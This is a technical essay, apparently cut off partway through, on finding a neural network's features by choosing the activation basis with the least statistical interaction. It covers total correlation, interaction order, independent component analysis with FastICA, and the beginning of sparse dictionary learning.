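# Choosing the Basis with the Least Statistical Interaction as a Way to Find a Neural Network's Features

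## What interaction order is, and why it changes with the coordinates

An artificial neural network computes its output by turning each input into a long list of numbers at every layer. The list at one layer for one input is called an activation. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute and how, want to know what the numbers represent, for example that a sentence is in French or that an image contains a curve. A feature is a property that the network itself represents and uses. Features are hard to identify because an activation is a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and infinitely many coordinate systems can describe the same point, just as a surveyor can record a house's position by north and east or by its distance along two slanting roads. One statistical proposal is to record the activations for many inputs, measure how strongly the coordinates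 depend on one another in each system, and choose the system in which the dependence is weakest or involves the smallest groups of variables. Its coordinates are then the candidates for the network's features.

### Bases, privileged and not

A basis is a set of directions, or more generally of derived variables, in which to write activations, and the coordinates are the values along them. Every network comes with one basis that has an axis for each neuron. Whether those axes are special depends on the operation the network applies next. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the standard argument in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose the next step only multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights. We can then apply any invertible linear map to the activation and its inverse to the weights that follow, and the network will compute the same function, even though each axis now carries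 a different mixture of the old ones. The original axes are therefore not special, and the basis is called "not privileged". Many layers, however, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Because that function acts along the neuron axes, the basis can no longer be changed freely. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, though Elhage and colleagues stress that they often don't.

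In language models, much of the interest is in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves, for an idealized class of such networks, that an exact change of basis can preserve the whole network while mixing all of its native coordinates. In practice a privileged basis emerges anyway, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm whose updates depend on the axes in which the weights are written. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit of one model to the best-correlated axis of another over 627 sentences. They then rotated the axes at random, which preserves every distance between activations, and matched again. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop that appeared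 in all 12 pairs of models. The native axes also fell well short of the best rotation the researchers could find. So the neuron axes of a language model are not arbitrary, but they leave room for a criterion that picks better ones.

### Measuring dependence, and splitting it by order

The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits needed to state its value: H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47. If several variables are independent, their joint entropy is the sum of their separate entropies. If they are not, the joint entropy is smaller, and the shortfall is the total correlation:

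TC = H(x₁) + H(x₂) + … + H(x_N) − H(x₁, x₂, …, x_N)

It is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Relabelling or rescaling the variables one at a time leaves it unchanged, as Pérez-Reche (2026) points out in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*. Only a change of coordinates that mixes variables can raise or lower it.

Total correlation measures all the dependence among a set of variables, without separating dependence within pairs from dependence that involves larger groups. *Network information and connected correlations* (Schneidman, Still and colleagues, 2003) separates it by group size. For each size k, the method considers every distribution that agrees with the data on all groups of k variables and selects the one with the highest entropy, which has no structure beyond what those groups require. For k = 1 this is the independent model. For k = 2 it is the pairwise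 model, which is constrained only by the statistics of single variables and pairs. For k = N, where N is the number of variables, it is the true distribution. The entropy never increases as k rises, and the drop from k − 1 to k is the contribution of order k. The contributions of orders two through N add up to the total correlation.

Interaction order is then the smallest k at which the maximum-entropy distribution is already the true one. Pérez-Reche gives an equivalent form for distributions in which every configuration has some probability: the logarithm of the probability is a sum of terms, none of which involves more than k variables. For variables that take the values +1 and −1, the pairwise model has the form

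p(s) ∝ exp( Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ )

with one bias h for each variable and one coupling J for each pair. Physicists know it as the Ising model, which they use for magnets.

The second-order contribution can differ from the sum of the dependences between pairs. With three copies of one fair coin flip, each pair shares 1 bit, so the sum is 3 bits. But the total correlation, all of which is second-order, is only 2 bits, because if two of the pairs match, the third must match too.

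### Why pairs became the reference point

Pairwise models are well regarded largely because of an experiment on salamander eyes. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006) recorded 40 output neurons of the retina as it responded to films of natural scenes. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows and noted whether each neuron fired in each window. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible firing patterns, few enough to count directly in about an hour of recording. Nearly all the correlations between pairs were weak, yet a model that treated the neurons as independent failed badly. It predicted that one pattern would appear once in three years, but that pattern occurred about once a minute. The pairwise model, which has 55 adjustable numbers for ten neurons, captured roughly 90% of the total correlation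 in the retina and over 95% in cultured cortical neurons.

This was surprising because, as Meshulam and Bialek (2024) explain in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, a single cell inside the retina can drive or inhibit many output neurons at once, which gave good reason to expect interactions among larger groups that pairs alone would not reveal. It was also very convenient, because the number of possible interactions grows so quickly with group size that there is never enough data to measure them all.

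The result holds less well with more neurons. Meshulam and Bialek recount that with 40 neurons, the predicted number firing together had small but statistically clear errors. With about 100 neurons the errors were larger, and the modellers added another constraint to match the number firing together.

A good pairwise fit is also only limited evidence that the variables in the underlying system interact in pairs. In *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models*, Merchan and Nemenman (2015) simulated networks of up to 22 binary variables that interacted only in threes or only in fours. The pairwise model's error almost never exceeded 0.3 bits per variable. Where dense constraints confined a network to a few dozen likely states, the error dropped to between 0.04 and 0.07. Many strong constraints make some pairs correlated by chance, and a pairwise model can use those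 correlations to approximate the larger interactions. Low interaction order in a set of measurements may therefore come from strong constraints rather than from a pairwise mechanism.

The variables in the retina experiment were single neurons, and nobody had to argue about that choice. Someone choosing a basis for a residual stream has every reason to ask how the numbers would look if each variable were a combination of several neurons, a question that an experimenter with electrodes has no reason to consider.

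### Three coins, three descriptions

A small example shows how much hangs on the answer. Let s₁ and s₂ be fair coins with the values +1 and −1, and let s₃ be their product. Only four outcomes can occur, each a quarter of the time:

| s₁ | s₂ | s₃ = s₁s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two columns show all four combinations equally often, so every pair of variables is independent. Yet any two variables determine the third. The separate entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit. The maximum-entropy distribution that matches the pairs makes all eight possible triples equally likely, so its entropy is still 3 bits. The entropy falls to 2 bits only when the distribution must match the full triple, so the whole bit is third-order. According to *When Do Microcircuits Produce Beyond-Pairwise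 Correlations?* (Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues, 2010), no distribution that treats three binary cells alike can have more than 1 bit of third-order interaction.

Now keep s₁ and s₂, and replace s₃ with t = s₁s₂s₃. The change is reversible, because s₃ = s₁s₂t. But s₃ equals s₁s₂, so t is a square, and it is +1 in every row. A constant has no entropy and depends on nothing. The separate entropies are 1, 1 and 0, the joint entropy is still 2, and the total correlation is zero. The strongest third-order dependence that three such variables can have has vanished, with no change to the data. (A reversible change of binary variables by multiplication, like this one, is a gauge transformation.)

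Only the sum of the separate entropies fell. The joint entropy cannot change, because a reversible recoding of discrete variables relabels the outcomes without changing their probabilities. Minimizing total correlation over such recodings therefore means finding variables that are individually as predictable as possible.

The change of coordinates can also remove the total correlation when t is not constant. If s₃ differs from s₁s₂ in a random 10% of cases, the joint entropy rises to 2.47 bits and the total correlation of the original variables falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. Every pair of them is still independent, so all of the total correlation is still third-order. The new variable t is −1 exactly when s₃ differs from s₁s₂. These errors are independent of s₁ and s₂, so the three new variables are independent and their total correlation is again zero.

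An intermediate description keeps s₁ and s₂ and uses s₂s₃ as the third variable. This product equals s₁ nine times in ten and is independent of s₂, so the same 0.53 bits are now a pairwise interaction between s₁ and s₂s₃.

| Variables (10% noise) | Interaction order | Bits beyond pairs | Total correlation in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, s₂, s₃ | 3 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| s₁, s₂, s₂s₃ | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
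| s₁, s₂, s₁s₂s₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So one source of data can be third-order, pairwise or free of interaction altogether, depending on which variables the analyst writes down.

The total correlation in the new variables is zero only if errors in s₃ are independent of the coins. If s₃ is instead wrong in 10% of the cases where both coins show +1, and never otherwise, the total correlation is 0.88 bits in the original variables and 0.05 bits in the new ones. Schneidman and colleagues tried several kinds of noise on logical gates and likewise found that noise can give a purely third-order gate a pairwise component. Real activations are probably closer to the case with dependent errors than to the one with independent errors.

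### Three ways to read "least interaction"

The table gives the order of the dependence and two measures of its amount, information beyond pairs and total correlation. The proposal could mean choosing the basis that minimizes any one of the three. If some basis makes the variables fully independent, it minimizes all three. But information beyond pairs is zero in both the second and third rows, so an analyst who minimized only that could stop at a description in which two variables are near-copies of each other.

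When the search can't reach a basis whose variables are independent, the tests can disagree about which basis is best. Let a, b and c be independent coins with values +1 and −1, where c is fair and a and b are each +1 with probability 0.9. Suppose the search can reach only two descriptions. The first is c, ca, cb, which consists of a fair coin and two noisy copies of it. Its total correlation is 1.06 bits, all of it pairwise. The second is c, a, cab, which has a total correlation of 0.53 bits, of which 0.21 lie beyond pairs. Minimizing interaction order or information beyond pairs selects the first description, while minimizing total correlation selects the second.

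Choosing the basis with the lowest order also has a practical weakness, because even a faint dependence among all N variables makes the order N. Measured data will show such a dependence in practically any basis, if only because of sampling error. To make the test usable, the analyst has to decide how much misfit to ignore, and then it is no longer purely a test of order.

Searching for the linear basis with the least information beyond pairs cannot single out a basis for Gaussian data. *Bayesian estimation of correlation functions* (2022) includes a proof that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with given means and second moments. The logarithm of its density contains squares of single variables and products of two, but no products of three or more, so a Gaussian has no interactions beyond pairs. Any invertible linear change of coordinates turns a Gaussian into another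 Gaussian, so its information beyond pairs is zero in every linear basis.

For Gaussian data, total correlation rules out correlated bases but can't choose among uncorrelated ones. The entropy formula in *Multiscale Complexity of Correlated Gaussians* gives the total correlation of a Gaussian as half the difference between the sum of the logarithms of the variances and the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix. This is zero when the coordinates are uncorrelated and positive otherwise. Once the coordinates are uncorrelated and scaled to equal variance, every rotation of them is also uncorrelated, so total correlation can distinguish between these rotations only if the data are not Gaussian. In *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, Cardoso (2003) proved more generally that, under linear changes of coordinates, dependence splits into one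 term for the correlation of the components and one for their non-Gaussianity.

Network activations need not be Gaussian, and nonlinear layers make them less so. Barreiro and colleagues note that even thresholding Gaussian inputs can create correlations that pairwise statistics do not explain. But the closer the activations are to Gaussian, the less we can learn about the right axes by counting pairs and triples.

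Some researchers use "higher-order" to mean synergy, where variables provide more information together than they do separately, but synergy is different from interaction order. *Understanding interdependency through complex information sharing* (2015) gives a Gaussian example in which A and B are independent, so B alone doesn't help predict A, but B and the sum A + B together determine it. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) surveyed three-variable models with only pairwise couplings and found that 45% of them were predominantly synergistic. A basis can therefore have a lot of synergy even when it has no interactions beyond pairs.

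### The positions in dispute

The most direct version of the proposal looks for coordinates that are statistically independent. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) use independent component analysis, which removes the correlations from a language model's activations and then rotates to the most non-Gaussian coordinates. Supporters of sparse dictionary learning instead look for features that are rarely active, and allow more of them than the space has dimensions. One objection to both approaches is that low order is a property of the description rather than the network. Beretta, Battistin and colleagues (2017) show in *The Stochastic complexity of spin models* that gauge transformations can map pairwise interactions to interactions of any order, and conclude that low order has no privileged status. Others would still search for a simple description but measure simplicity by description length,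 the number of bits needed to state a model and then the data given the model. These views differ on whether the search returns one basis or many, how much dependence is left in the best one, and whether the network's own computation uses it.

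## The case for independence: independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) offers the best argument that the least-dependent basis is a fact about the data and not an analyst's preference. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined the ICA of a set of variables as the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. If the data come from independent sources, a theorem guarantees that essentially only one linear basis has independent coordinates. Given enough data, analysts who start from different coordinates or measure dependence differently should therefore find the same directions.

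### Activations as mixtures of independent sources

The usual illustration is a room in which two people talk at once while two microphones record them. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on where it stands. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, explain that we can recover the voices without knowing the weights, as long as the voices are statistically independent and not Gaussian. With n voices and n microphones, the model is

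x = As

where x is the vector of recordings, s is the vector of voices, or sources, and A is an invertible n × n matrix of weights. We observe only x.

For a neural network, x is an activation with its mean subtracted. Each column of A is a direction in activation space, and the matching source is how much of that direction the activation contains on a given input. So an activation is a weighted sum of n directions, and the weights vary independently of one another across inputs. The directions can lie at any angle to one another, provided that none is a linear combination of the rest. The inverse matrix W = A⁻¹ recovers the sources, s = Wx, and each row of W holds the weights that compute one source from the activation.

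The data cannot determine the order of the sources, because we can write the terms of a sum in any order. They also cannot determine a source's sign or scale, because multiplying a source by any nonzero number and dividing its column by the same number leaves every activation unchanged. By convention, each source has a variance of 1.

Uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other, so looking for zero correlation isn't enough. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of two variables that take the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. Their correlation is zero, yet whenever one of them is not 0, the other must be. Each has an entropy of 1.5 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the four points become the corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes. Each new coordinate is equally likely to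 take either of two values, regardless of the other coordinate, so the total correlation is zero. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds uncorrelated directions in order of their variance, gives no reason to prefer the second pair of axes here, because the variance is the same in every direction.

### Why only one basis has independent coordinates

Engineers could separate mixed signals before they knew why the method worked. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, date the first solution to 1985 and the explanation to the early 1990s, when Comon proved the following. Let the sources be mutually independent, with none of them constant and at most one of them Gaussian. Let y = Ms be any invertible linear mixture of them, with as many outputs as sources. Then these conditions are equivalent:

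- every pair of outputs is independent;
- all the outputs are mutually independent;
- each output is a single source, possibly rescaled or with its sign reversed.

Any linear basis for the activations gives outputs of this kind, so a basis with independent coordinates is unique up to order, sign and scale.

The proof depends on a fact about Gaussians that Darmois and Skitovich each published in 1953. Take some independent variables u₁, …, u_N and form two weighted sums of them:

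v₁ = a₁u₁ + … + a_N u_N
v₂ = b₁u₁ + … + b_N u_N

Darmois and Skitovich proved that if the sums v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both is Gaussian or constant. Two sums that share a variable are usually dependent, but Gaussian variables are an exception because their effects can cancel. For example, if u₁ and u₂ are independent Gaussians with equal variance, then u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂ are independent.

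Pavan and Miranda set out the argument using characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable u is the average of exp(iωu), as a function of ω, and for a sum of independent variables it is the product of the separate characteristic functions. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so if v₁ and v₂ are independent, then

Σ ψᵢ(aᵢω₁ + bᵢω₂) = g₁(ω₁) + g₂(ω₂)

where ψᵢ is the logarithm of the characteristic function of uᵢ. The right-hand side has no term that involves both ω₁ and ω₂. On the left, each function takes a blend of the two and would ordinarily produce such terms, which must therefore cancel. A lemma shows that they can cancel only if the functions ψᵢ of the shared variables are polynomials. By a theorem usually credited to Marcinkiewicz, the only variables for which ψ is a polynomial are constants and Gaussians.

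The uniqueness theorem follows in a few steps. Suppose the outputs are pairwise independent but some of them mix several sources. Independent outputs are uncorrelated, so if we scale the sources and outputs to unit variance, M must be a rotation, perhaps with a reflection. A rotation cannot spread just one source over several outputs, because if every other source had its own output, only one output would remain for the last source. So at least two sources each appear in two or more outputs. Since those outputs are independent, both sources must be Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption that at most one is. The theorem allows one Gaussian source because only one direction remains for it once the other axes are fixed.

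*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a shorter proof for sources with smooth densities that makes clearer what distinguishes the right axes. If the coordinates are independent, the logarithm of the joint density is a sum of functions of one coordinate each. Its mixed second derivatives are then zero, so the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log density curves, is diagonal at every point. A matrix whose diagonal entries all differ is diagonal in only one orthogonal basis, up to order and sign. The proof therefore needs only one point where the log density curves by a different amount along each source's axis. Such a point always exists for non-Gaussian sources, because the curvature of their log densities varies from place to place. A Gaussian's log density has the same curvature everywhere, so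 once the variances are equal, the joint log density curves equally in every direction and the matrix is diagonal in every orthogonal basis.

The theorem gives supporters of ICA an answer to the problem that the residual stream's basis is arbitrary. If we apply an invertible map B to the activations and compensate in the weights that follow, the new activations are Bx = (BA)s, which is another linear mixture of the same sources. In principle, ICA recovers the same sources from either version of the network. PCA does not, because stretching one axis changes which directions have the most variance. In *An introduction to independent component analysis*, De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle similarly note that PCA leaves a rotation undetermined and that requiring independence removes that freedom.

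Independent component analysis can use different measures of dependence. Schell and Oberhauser (2021), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals*, state the result for any measure that is zero exactly when the components are independent. After whitening, which removes all correlation, minimizing any such measure over rotations recovers the sources.

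### Why checking pairs is enough

Variables can be independent in pairs and still depend on one another as a group, as the three coins did. The assumptions of Comon's theorem rule this out, so if every pair of outputs is independent, the whole set is too, and no interaction of third or higher order is left. The three coins therefore are not an invertible linear mixture of three independent sources, which means no linear change of basis can make them independent.

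If the ICA model holds, an analyst can search for a basis in which every pair of coordinates is independent, and all the coordinates will then be jointly independent. This is useful because higher-order dependence is hard to measure. Estimating the total correlation of 1,000 coordinates directly requires their joint distribution in 1,000 dimensions, while each of their 499,500 pairs has only a two-dimensional distribution.

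The inference from pairs to the whole set depends on the assumption that fully independent sources exist. Pavan and Miranda note that if the sources are only pairwise independent, making the outputs pairwise independent does not in general separate them. The theorem also applies only to exact independence. It does not limit how much higher-order dependence could remain among coordinates whose pairs are only nearly independent, as with any real set of activations.

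### From least dependence to least Gaussian

A search for the independent basis begins with whitening, a linear change of coordinates that leaves every coordinate uncorrelated with the others and with a variance of 1. If the covariance matrix of the activations is EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are its eigenvectors and D holds its eigenvalues, then the whitened activation is

x̃ = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x

Whitened activations are still a linear mixture of the sources, x̃ = Ãs. Both x̃ and s have identity covariance, so ÃÃᵀ must also be the identity, which makes Ã a rotation, possibly with a reflection. This leaves n(n − 1)/2 angles to find, one for each pair of axes, instead of n² weights. Hyvärinen and Oja describe whitening as solving half of the problem.

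We now have to find the rotation with the lowest total correlation. That means comparing entropies, and for a continuous variable the entropy is −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy. Unlike the entropy of coins, it can change when we recode the variables reversibly, since stretching a distribution spreads it out and raises its entropy. Under a linear map y = Wx, the joint entropy changes by exactly the logarithm of the factor by which W expands volumes:

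H(y) = H(x) + log |det W|

A rotation does not stretch or compress the distribution. Its determinant is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the joint entropy stays the same. Rotating the axes can therefore lower the total correlation only by lowering the sum of the coordinates' separate entropies.

Since the Gaussian has the highest entropy for its variance, and whitened coordinates have a variance of 1 at every rotation, none of them can have more entropy than a standard Gaussian. Negentropy, J, is the amount by which a variable falls short of that maximum. If we replace each separate entropy with the Gaussian's entropy minus J, the total correlation becomes

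TC(y) = C − Σ J(yᵢ)

where C, the negentropy of the joint distribution, is the same for every rotation. Minimizing the total correlation of whitened coordinates is therefore the same as making them, in total, as non-Gaussian as possible.

The central limit theorem explains why this works. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so an axis that mixes several sources usually looks more Gaussian than an axis that isolates one. Hyvärinen and Oja write that, with n sources, non-Gaussianity has 2n local maxima over all possible directions, two for each source because a source and its negative are equally non-Gaussian.

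### Two sources, rotated

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, so a variable that follows it is usually near zero and occasionally large. If two independent Laplace sources, s₁ and s₂, each have a variance of 1, rotating the axes by an angle θ gives the coordinates y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ and y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ. These coordinates are uncorrelated at every angle, so correlation can't be used to find the sources' axes.

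Excess kurtosis can distinguish the original coordinates from rotated ones. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace variable. Hyvärinen and Oja show that the excess kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their values, and that scaling a variable by a factor a multiplies its value by a⁴. So rotating two independent Laplace variables with variance 1 by an angle θ gives coordinates that each have an excess kurtosis of 3cos⁴θ + 3sin⁴θ.

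| Rotation | Each coordinate (Laplace) | Sum (Laplace) | Sum (Gaussian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 15° | 2.63 | 5.25 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.88 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 90° | 3 | 6 | 0 |

At 45 degrees, cos⁴θ and sin⁴θ are both one quarter, so each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of 1.5 and the sum falls from 6 to 3. At 90 degrees, the axes line up with the sources again, in a different order, and the sum returns to 6. Someone who saw only the rotated data could find the original axes by rotating until the sum peaked.

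Calculating the entropies gives the same answer. Each Laplace source has a negentropy of about 0.104 bits, and each coordinate at 45 degrees has about 0.035. The total correlation is therefore zero on the original axes and about 0.14 bits at 45 degrees. This difference is small even though the sources are clearly not Gaussian, and an algorithm has to detect it in a finite sample. A criterion that counted only information beyond pairs would be zero in both bases, because two variables have no such information.

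With two Gaussian sources, the last column of the table is all zeros, because rotating whitened Gaussians leaves their distribution unchanged. Even unlimited data would not reveal the sources' original axes. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in factor analysis, an older statistical method that assumes Gaussian factors and so cannot determine their rotation. They add that a linear mixture can be identified in other ways when the data form a time series, for example by using the correlation between a source's successive values. Plain ICA treats the activations for a passage of text as an unordered collection, so it makes no use of word order.

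Summing kurtoses works here because both sources have heavy tails. Light-tailed sources have negative excess kurtosis, such as −1.2 for a uniform distribution. If we mix a uniform source with one whose excess kurtosis is 1, the plain sum is −0.2 on the correct axes and −0.1 at 45 degrees, so maximizing it would give the worst possible rotation. Zarzoso, Comon and Phlypo proved that after whitening, a weighted sum of kurtoses is a valid criterion if each weight has the same sign as the kurtosis of its source. If we don't know the signs in advance, we can avoid the problem by summing the absolute values or squares of the kurtoses.

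### How FastICA finds the directions

FastICA is a widely used algorithm for this search. Calculating negentropy exactly would require an estimate of each coordinate's whole distribution, and kurtosis is a fragile substitute. Because kurtosis uses fourth powers, a value ten standard deviations from the mean counts 10,000 times as much as a value one standard deviation away, so a few outliers can determine the answer. FastICA instead uses the approximation

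J(y) ∝ (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²

where E stands for an average, ν is a standard Gaussian variable and G is a function that grows slowly, such as log cosh y. The formula compares the average of G over the data with what a Gaussian would give.

To find one source, FastICA starts with a random direction w of length 1 in the whitened space and repeatedly applies the update

w ← E[x̃ g(wᵀx̃)] − E[g′(wᵀx̃)] w

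after which it rescales w to length 1. Here g is the derivative of G, which for log cosh is the hyperbolic tangent. The algorithm stops when w no longer turns.

The update comes from Newton's method. At a peak of E[G(wᵀx̃)] among vectors of length 1, the gradient must point along w, so E[x̃ g(wᵀx̃)] = βw for some number β. Solving this equation by Newton's method normally requires inverting a large matrix that contains the average of x̃x̃ᵀg′(wᵀx̃). FastICA approximates this average of a product by the product of two averages. Since whitening has made the average of x̃x̃ᵀ the identity, the matrix becomes a multiple of the identity, and inverting it only requires dividing by a single number. The algorithm also has no step size to tune.

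The update is easiest to understand when G is the fourth power, so that the algorithm looks for extreme kurtosis. Let zᵢ be the weight that the current direction puts on source i, and κᵢ the excess kurtosis of that source. The update replaces each zᵢ with a multiple of κᵢzᵢ³. The two Laplace sources have the same κ, so each update cubes the ratio of their weights. If the weights start at 0.8 and 0.6, their ratio grows from 1.33 to 2.4 after one update, 13 after two and more than 2,300 after three, so w quickly converges to a single source. A start at exactly 45 degrees would stay there, but even a slight imbalance grows in the same way. A Gaussian source has zero κ, so its weight disappears at the first update, and if all the sources are Gaussian, the update gives no direction.

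To find the remaining sources, the analyst runs the algorithm again and, after every update, subtracts the part of w that lies along the directions already found. Alternatively, FastICA can update all the directions together and then make them perpendicular without giving any of them priority.

### Sources that the experimenters knew about

The best evidence that ICA can find real sources comes from data whose sources the researchers already knew. Hyvärinen and Oja describe an experiment by Vigário and colleagues with a helmet that records the brain's magnetic field on 122 channels. The researchers asked the wearer to blink, move the eyes from side to side and clench the teeth, and they placed a digital watch a metre away. They then ran FastICA on the recordings, without giving it the separate electrical measurements of the eyes and heart. It returned one component for the blinks, one for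 the horizontal eye movements, one for the heartbeat and two for the clenching, which seemed to come from two sets of muscles. After the researchers filtered out the slowest signals, it also isolated the watch.

The algorithm was not instructed to look for any of these sources, and a merely convenient set of axes would not be expected to give a wristwatch its own component. But the experiment suited ICA, because magnetic fields from different places add up linearly and there is no reason to expect a watch and a jaw muscle to be active together. Neither is guaranteed for a language model's activations, and the properties of a text that the model might represent, such as its language, topic and tone, often occur together.

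A second application in the same paper is closer to interpretability research, because the true sources were unknown. Kiviluoto and Oja collected 140 weeks of cash flow from 40 shops in one retail chain, reduced the data to five dimensions and extracted five components. Two of them followed sudden changes around holidays such as Christmas, one followed slower seasonal variation and one looked like a trend. The fifth might have reflected the chain's position against its competitors, though Hyvärinen and Oja allow that other readings are possible. These interpretations are plausible, but there were no known sources to check them against. It is also doubtful that holiday peaks and seasonal swings are independent, since both follow the calendar, and the algorithm would have returned five components whether or not the sources were independent.

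### When there are no independent sources

Under Comon's definition, any data have an ICA, because at least one rotation of the whitened coordinates minimizes total correlation. The uniqueness theorem applies only if that minimum is zero. If the minimum is above zero, the theorem does not rule out several equally good bases, even when the data are far from Gaussian.

The independence of the sources makes the basis unique, and non-Gaussianity is only the means of finding it. Points spread evenly around a circle, for example, have two uncorrelated coordinates. When scaled to unit variance, each has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, so both are far from Gaussian. They are also strongly dependent, since one coordinate determines the other up to its sign. Rotating a circle leaves it unchanged, so the kurtosis and the dependence are the same for every choice of axes. FastICA would still return a pair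 of directions from a finite sample, but chance irregularities in the sample would determine which pair.

Hyvärinen and Oja state that when the ICA model is false, the algorithm performs projection pursuit, a technique that looks for interesting views of high-dimensional data and treats the Gaussian view as the least interesting. The resulting directions can still be useful, for instance because they separate clusters that PCA would leave on top of one another, but they are no longer the uniquely correct coordinates. The analyst cannot tell from the components alone whether the model holds, and has to measure the dependence that remains between them.

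Defenders of ICA can fairly say that the sources need not be exactly independent. Hyvärinen and Oja make that point about voices in a room, and it seems reasonable if the dependence between the sources is small compared with the difference in dependence between the best rotation and the other rotations. The Laplace example suggests it might have to be very small, since even the worst rotation of those two sources adds only 0.14 bits of dependence.

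### Why the coordinates should be linear

The uniqueness also disappears if we allow nonlinear changes of coordinates, because these can produce independent variables even from dependent sources (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021, *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*). So the case for ICA depends on a reason to consider only linear changes. Hyvärinen and Oja say that people often choose linear representations because they are simple to compute and think about. Choosing them for convenience would leave the resulting basis partly up to the analyst.

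In a neural network, a better reason to prefer linear coordinates to arbitrary recodings is that they are directly available to the next layer. A layer typically begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, often after rescaling it, so each neuron in that layer starts from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. An ICA coordinate is also such a weighted sum, so the next layer could compute it in one step by using the corresponding row of W as its weights. The product s₁s₂s₃, which removed all the dependence from the three coins, is not a weighted sum of the coins, so a network would need a nonlinear operation to compute it.

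This is a good reason to exclude nonlinear coordinates, but it doesn't favour the ICA basis over other linear bases. The next layer can read a mixture of two sources as easily as either source alone. The reason to prefer unmixed sources has to come from the statistics, and whether the network computes with unmixed sources is a separate, empirical question.

When there are more sources than dimensions, there may be no linear basis whose coordinates are independent. Suppose that three independent, non-Gaussian sources each have their own direction in a plane, with no two directions parallel. A linear coordinate can ignore a source only if its weights are perpendicular to that source's direction, and in a plane they can be perpendicular to at most one of the three. Each coordinate therefore mixes at least two sources, so any two coordinates share at least one source and, by the result of Darmois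 and Skitovich, cannot be independent. Describing such data by its sources requires more directions than the space has dimensions, which dictionary learning provides. Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the probabilistic version of dictionary learning as nearly the same model as ICA, with extra components and a noise term.

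## The case for sparsity: dictionary learning with more features than dimensions

For a layer with 768 dimensions, ICA returns at most 768 components. A language model probably represents many more properties than that, from individual people to programming languages. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network fits them in by using overlapping directions, one for each feature. Overlap does little harm if only a few features are active at a time. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) takes a bound from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most K of N features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to K log(N/K) is enough to recover them. For a million features with 50 active, K log(N/K) is about 500.

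Sparse dictionary learning therefore drops the limit on the number of directions and requires each activation to use only a few of them. The idea is older than large language models. According to Klindt and colleagues, Faruqui and colleagues applied it to word vectors and asked people to pick the odd word out of lists drawn from single coordinates. People were right 57% of the time with the original coordinates and 71% with the sparse ones. The sparse coordinates were easier to interpret, but this does not show that a network uses them.

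### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation x as Wz + b. Each column of W is the direction of one latent, z lists the latents' activities, and b is a constant vector. Training minimizes the average over inputs of

‖x − Wz − b‖² + 2λ Σ zⱼ

where no activity can be negative and every direction has length 1. The squared term measures reconstruction error. The sum of activities is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how much error the SAE will accept for a lower penalty. Without the fixed length, training could shrink the penalty for free by lengthening the directions and reducing the activities.

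Finding the best z for each activation would require a separate optimization. An SAE instead computes z in one step, by multiplying the activation by a second matrix, adding a bias to each latent and setting negative results to zero. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares this design with four variants, including TopK, which keeps only the k largest activities, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent.

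### The assumption of independent causes

The L1 penalty has a probabilistic interpretation that connects it to ICA. Suppose that x = Wz + b plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each dimension, and that the activities have a prior distribution p(z). By Bayes' rule, the most probable z for a given x is the one that minimizes

‖x − Wz − b‖² / 2σ² − log p(z)

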